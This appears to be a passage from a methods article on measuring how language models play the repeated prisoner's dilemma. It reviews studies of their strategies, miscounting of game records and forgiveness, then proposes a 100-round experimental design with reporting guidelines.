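*Indirect tipping* (2026) put Fontana and colleagues' questions to four models, from the Phi, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families. All four always gave the right round number and reported past moves correctly at least 95% of the time, but their accuracy on how often a player had chosen a move ranged from 68% to 97%.

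Printing a fact also draws attention to it. The line "B has defected 12 times" corrects a model that had counted eight, but it may also make a model that had counted correctly more likely to retaliate. To separate these effects, we can look at rounds where the model gave the correct count without the line. If adding the line changes its moves in those rounds too, the line has an effect beyond correcting miscounts.

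A model can also fail to use a fact printed in its prompt, as Llama 2 seems to have done when it drifted back to cooperation even though its prompt included the totals. This control therefore removes errors in counting and adding, but not errors in using the result.

### Asking for the whole strategy in advance

A model doesn't need to track a long record if researchers ask it beforehand for its move in each situation. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, described the prisoner's dilemma with the neutral labels L and R and the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. They asked each model for its move in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. They repeated each question 50 times and accepted only a single letter as the answer. The table shows how often each model cooperated.

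| Model | First round | After both cooperated | After only the other player defected | After only the model defected | After both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 27 | 50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 |

GPT-4o's answers match the last-round version of grim trigger. Claude retaliates only when the other player alone has defected, a strategy known as Forgiver. Researchers can use all five probabilities to calculate how a model's strategy would do against any opponent, including ones it has never played. Claude's strategies came first in 12 of the 15 tournaments that Pal and colleagues calculated.

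The models could still misread the single round they saw. A model that always confused its own move with the other player's would give the same wrong answer 50 times. Even if the answers were independent, 0 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%.

The main objection is that a model may not play the way its answers suggest. Pal and colleagues also had the models play each other for ten rounds, with the full history in the prompt. When the prompt described the game as lasting at least ten rounds, every model cooperated in every round. This matches the models' earlier answers, but it tests only the first two columns of the table because no model defected.

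When the prompt gave the exact length of the game, GPT-5 defected in round 10 of every game and never earlier. The other four models cooperated to the end, although the prompt also stated the current round. But Claude and GPT-4o had defected in all 50 trials of a one-round game, which has the same incentives as a known last round. They may treat a partner who has cooperated nine times differently from a stranger, or they may not have taken into account that no round would follow. Asking them how many rounds remained would help us tell which.

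The answers also depend on how much history the prompt shows. After a round in which only Claude had defected, it cooperated 50 times out of 50 when the prompt showed only that round. When the prompt also showed the round before, Claude cooperated only if the other player alone had defected in that earlier round. Llama changed just as sharply when the prompt added that the game had a 1% chance of ending after each round. It then never cooperated after a round in which either player had defected.

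In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Lead to Cooperation*, Willis, Du and Leibo (2025) had ChatGPT-4o write complete strategies in words and then rewrite them in Python. For each of three prompt styles, they asked for 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies. The programs then played each other in matches of 1,000 rounds.

The neutral strategies behaved much like the cooperative ones. With the simplest prompt, both kinds averaged 2.99 or 3.00 points a round against each other and against their own kind, while aggressive strategies averaged 1.81 against other aggressive ones. Willis and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT-4o has a cooperative bias. The model wasn't reading the record during these matches, so losing track of the game can't explain its cooperation.

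However, a model may write better strategies than it plays. Willis and colleagues had models write strategies partly because models that pick one move at a time can miss simple patterns, such as an opponent copying their moves. Many of the written strategies included code to detect such patterns. Translating a strategy into code can also introduce mistakes, so researchers should first run the code on a few histories where they know the right move.

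We can test the objection by letting the model play normally and comparing its moves with those its declared strategy would make on the same histories. If the model departs from its strategy in round 3, when the record has only two lines, the length of the record isn't the cause. If it departs only in later rounds, and mostly when it also answers questions about the record incorrectly, reading errors are the likely cause.

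### Opponents with one best reply

Mistakes are easier to recognize when every situation has one best move, so Duffy and colleagues designed their experiment with people this way. Mutual cooperation earned each player 75 points, and mutual defection earned each 30. If only one player defected, the defector earned 120 and the other player 15. Against the grim-trigger computer, cooperating throughout was best if the chance of another round was above one half, and defecting throughout was best if it was below. The threshold is the same with the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

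Each participant played 24 games with six different chances of continuation. Participants had to answer every question in a quiz about the rules before they could start. In each round, the screen showed the move the computer was about to make, so they didn't need to remember anything or guess what their opponent would do. Playing a known program should have removed most of the reasons to be kind or to worry about fairness.

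This let the researchers separate mistakes from gambles. Cooperating after triggering the computer's permanent defection always loses 15 points, whereas a late switch to defection raises the score if the game happens to end there.

The two behaviors also changed in opposite directions with practice. Among the 100 students in the first experiment, the share of games with cooperation after an earlier defection fell from 8% in the first half to 4% in the second, while the share with a late switch to defection rose from 10% to 14%. The 149 online participants showed the same pattern. Cooperation after a defection seems to have been a mistake that people learned to avoid, and late defection a gamble they learned to take.

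Two players in a later version with longer games illustrate the difference. In a 15-round game, one cooperated for five rounds and then defected for the remaining ten. The other first defected in round 3 and then went back to cooperating five times, which lost 75 points in total. Such moves may not all be errors, since a few people may have wanted to check that the information on the screen was true.

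Duffy and colleagues chose grim trigger over tit-for-tat because a player who has defected against tit-for-tat can restore cooperation by cooperating. Against tit-for-tat, cooperating after one's own defection could therefore be either a mistake or a sensible repair.

Much of this design carries over to language models. The prompt can explain the program's rule and state its next move. If a model that is trying to earn points still cooperates after triggering the program, it probably didn't misread the record. The model may have made an execution error, favored one of the move labels, or cooperated out of a habit that extends even to a program that can't respond.

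Researchers should measure the share of quiz answers a model gets right instead of repeating the quiz until it passes, because the model may pass by luck and misunderstand the same rules in the next call. We also shouldn't expect a model's mistakes to fade from game to game unless the prompt includes its earlier games.

Announcing the opponent's strategy also changes what the experiment measures. Perfect play against a known program shows that a model can follow the game and act on what it knows, but not how it treats a partner whose intentions are unclear.

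### Editing the record

Researchers can also change the record without changing its length. *The Memory Curse* replaced real rounds with invented cooperation, which also changed how many defections the model saw. A narrower edit moves some of B's old defections to other rounds, keeping their number and the latest round the same. Tit-for-tat, grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift would all make the same next move with either record.

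A change in the model's move isn't necessarily an error, because a player may reasonably give recent defections more weight. The edit can also change what the record implies about B. Suppose B plays tit-for-tat and defected in round 5 because A had defected in round 4. If we move B's defection to round 15, B seems to have ignored A's defection and later defected for no reason.

Changing only the format avoids this problem. A table and a list of sentences can contain the same facts, so a player who responds only to the facts should make the same move with either. A model that changes its move is responding to something else, such as the layout, or misreading at least one version. If its move stays the same, it may still be misreading both versions in the same way.

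Such comparisons are harder in a live game because one different move can change every later round. It's cleaner to take a stored record from round 60, send it to the model in two formats, and compare the next move. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* uses fixed histories to isolate the effect of a message. But a fixed history can't show how small differences build up over a game, so we also need complete games.

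### A design for 100 rounds

Suppose we want to know why a model often cooperates after the other player defects. We have it play 100-round games against three opponents, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In the prompt, we tell it the number of rounds and ask it to earn as many points as it can. We label the moves with neutral letters and swap the letters in half the games to cancel out any preference for a letter.

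| Opponent | What the prompt reveals | What we look for |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | Its rule | Cooperation for 99 rounds, then defection |
| Grim trigger, already triggered | Its rule, and an invented record in which the model defected in round 5 | Defection in all 95 remaining rounds |
| Occasional defector, which defects in ten random rounds and otherwise cooperates | Nothing about its rule | How often the model cooperates after a defection |

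The invented record is necessary because a model that cooperates until the last round would never trigger the program, so we couldn't see whether the model goes back to cooperating afterwards.

The model plays each opponent with two versions of the record. The plain version lists all earlier moves in order, without round numbers or totals. The second adds a line with the current round, B's last move, each player's number of defections and both totals. Against grim trigger, the line also includes B's next move.

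Against the first opponent, the best possible score is 99 × 3 + 5 = 302. A model that defects in round 99 because it mistakes that round for the last scores 300. If it makes this mistake only when given the plain record, it probably miscounted. If a model cooperates even in the last round, as four of the five models did in Pal and colleagues' ten-round games, its moves don't show whether it knows the round number.

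After each defection by B, the occasional defector, we ask the model in separate calls what B just did, how often B has defected and which round it is. Before some games, we also ask the model for its strategy, and we later compare it with the model's moves. Finally, we take the plain record after B's tenth defection, put the same facts in a table and ask for the next move again.

The explanations predict different results.

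| Why the model cooperates after defections | Effect of adding the facts | Answers to the questions | Against grim trigger, already triggered | Effect of the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It misreads the record | It cooperates less | Often wrong just before it cooperates | Sometimes cooperates, mainly with the plain record | May change its moves |
| It gives the wrong move by mistake | Little change | Mostly right | Sometimes cooperates, even when the prompt states B's next move | Little change |
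| It gives a long record too little weight | It may cooperate less | Mostly right | Cooperates more as the record grows | May change its moves |
| It chooses to forgive | Little change | Mostly right | Almost never cooperates | Little change |

More than one explanation can be true. For example, if adding the facts cuts cooperation after defections from 40% to 25%, misreading may account for up to 15 percentage points, and the remaining 25 points need another explanation.

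Each of the six combinations needs about 50 games. If the rate of cooperation after defections varies between games with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, 50 games per combination give the difference between two combinations a standard error of 6 points. A 15-point drop would then be unlikely to arise by chance. The standard error would be 9.5 points with 20 games, the number that *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) used for each pair of players, and 24.5 points with three, as in *The Memory Curse*.

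The full design has 300 games and 29,500 moves, plus the questions and the repeated prompts. This is a realistic size, since Pal and colleagues made about 40,000 model calls.

### What to report about the record

Readers can judge whether a lapse might explain a result only if they know what the model saw. A paper should therefore report:

- A complete prompt from late in a game, with the record filled in.
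- How many past rounds the record includes, in what order, and whether it numbers them.
- Whether the prompt states the current round, the length of the game and the totals.
- Whether the model sees its own earlier replies, and whether it can reason before it moves.
- How accurately the model answers questions about the record, separately for early and late rounds.
- The number of games in each condition, and how much the results vary between them.
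- How many replies the program couldn't read, and what it did with them.

Readers can also find mistakes in a printed prompt. In Pal and colleagues' printed template for two-round questions, the sentence about the latest round gives both players the same number of points, even when only one defected. This may be a typo in the paper, but if the prompts also contained it, the models received false information about the other player's score.

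Unreadable replies can easily distort the results. In the ten-round games of *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), the program prompts the model once more after an unreadable reply, then records a defection if the second reply is also unreadable. In the 100-round design, a single defection recorded this way would make the grim-trigger program defect for the rest of the game, so it would be better to stop the game at that point and report how often this happened.
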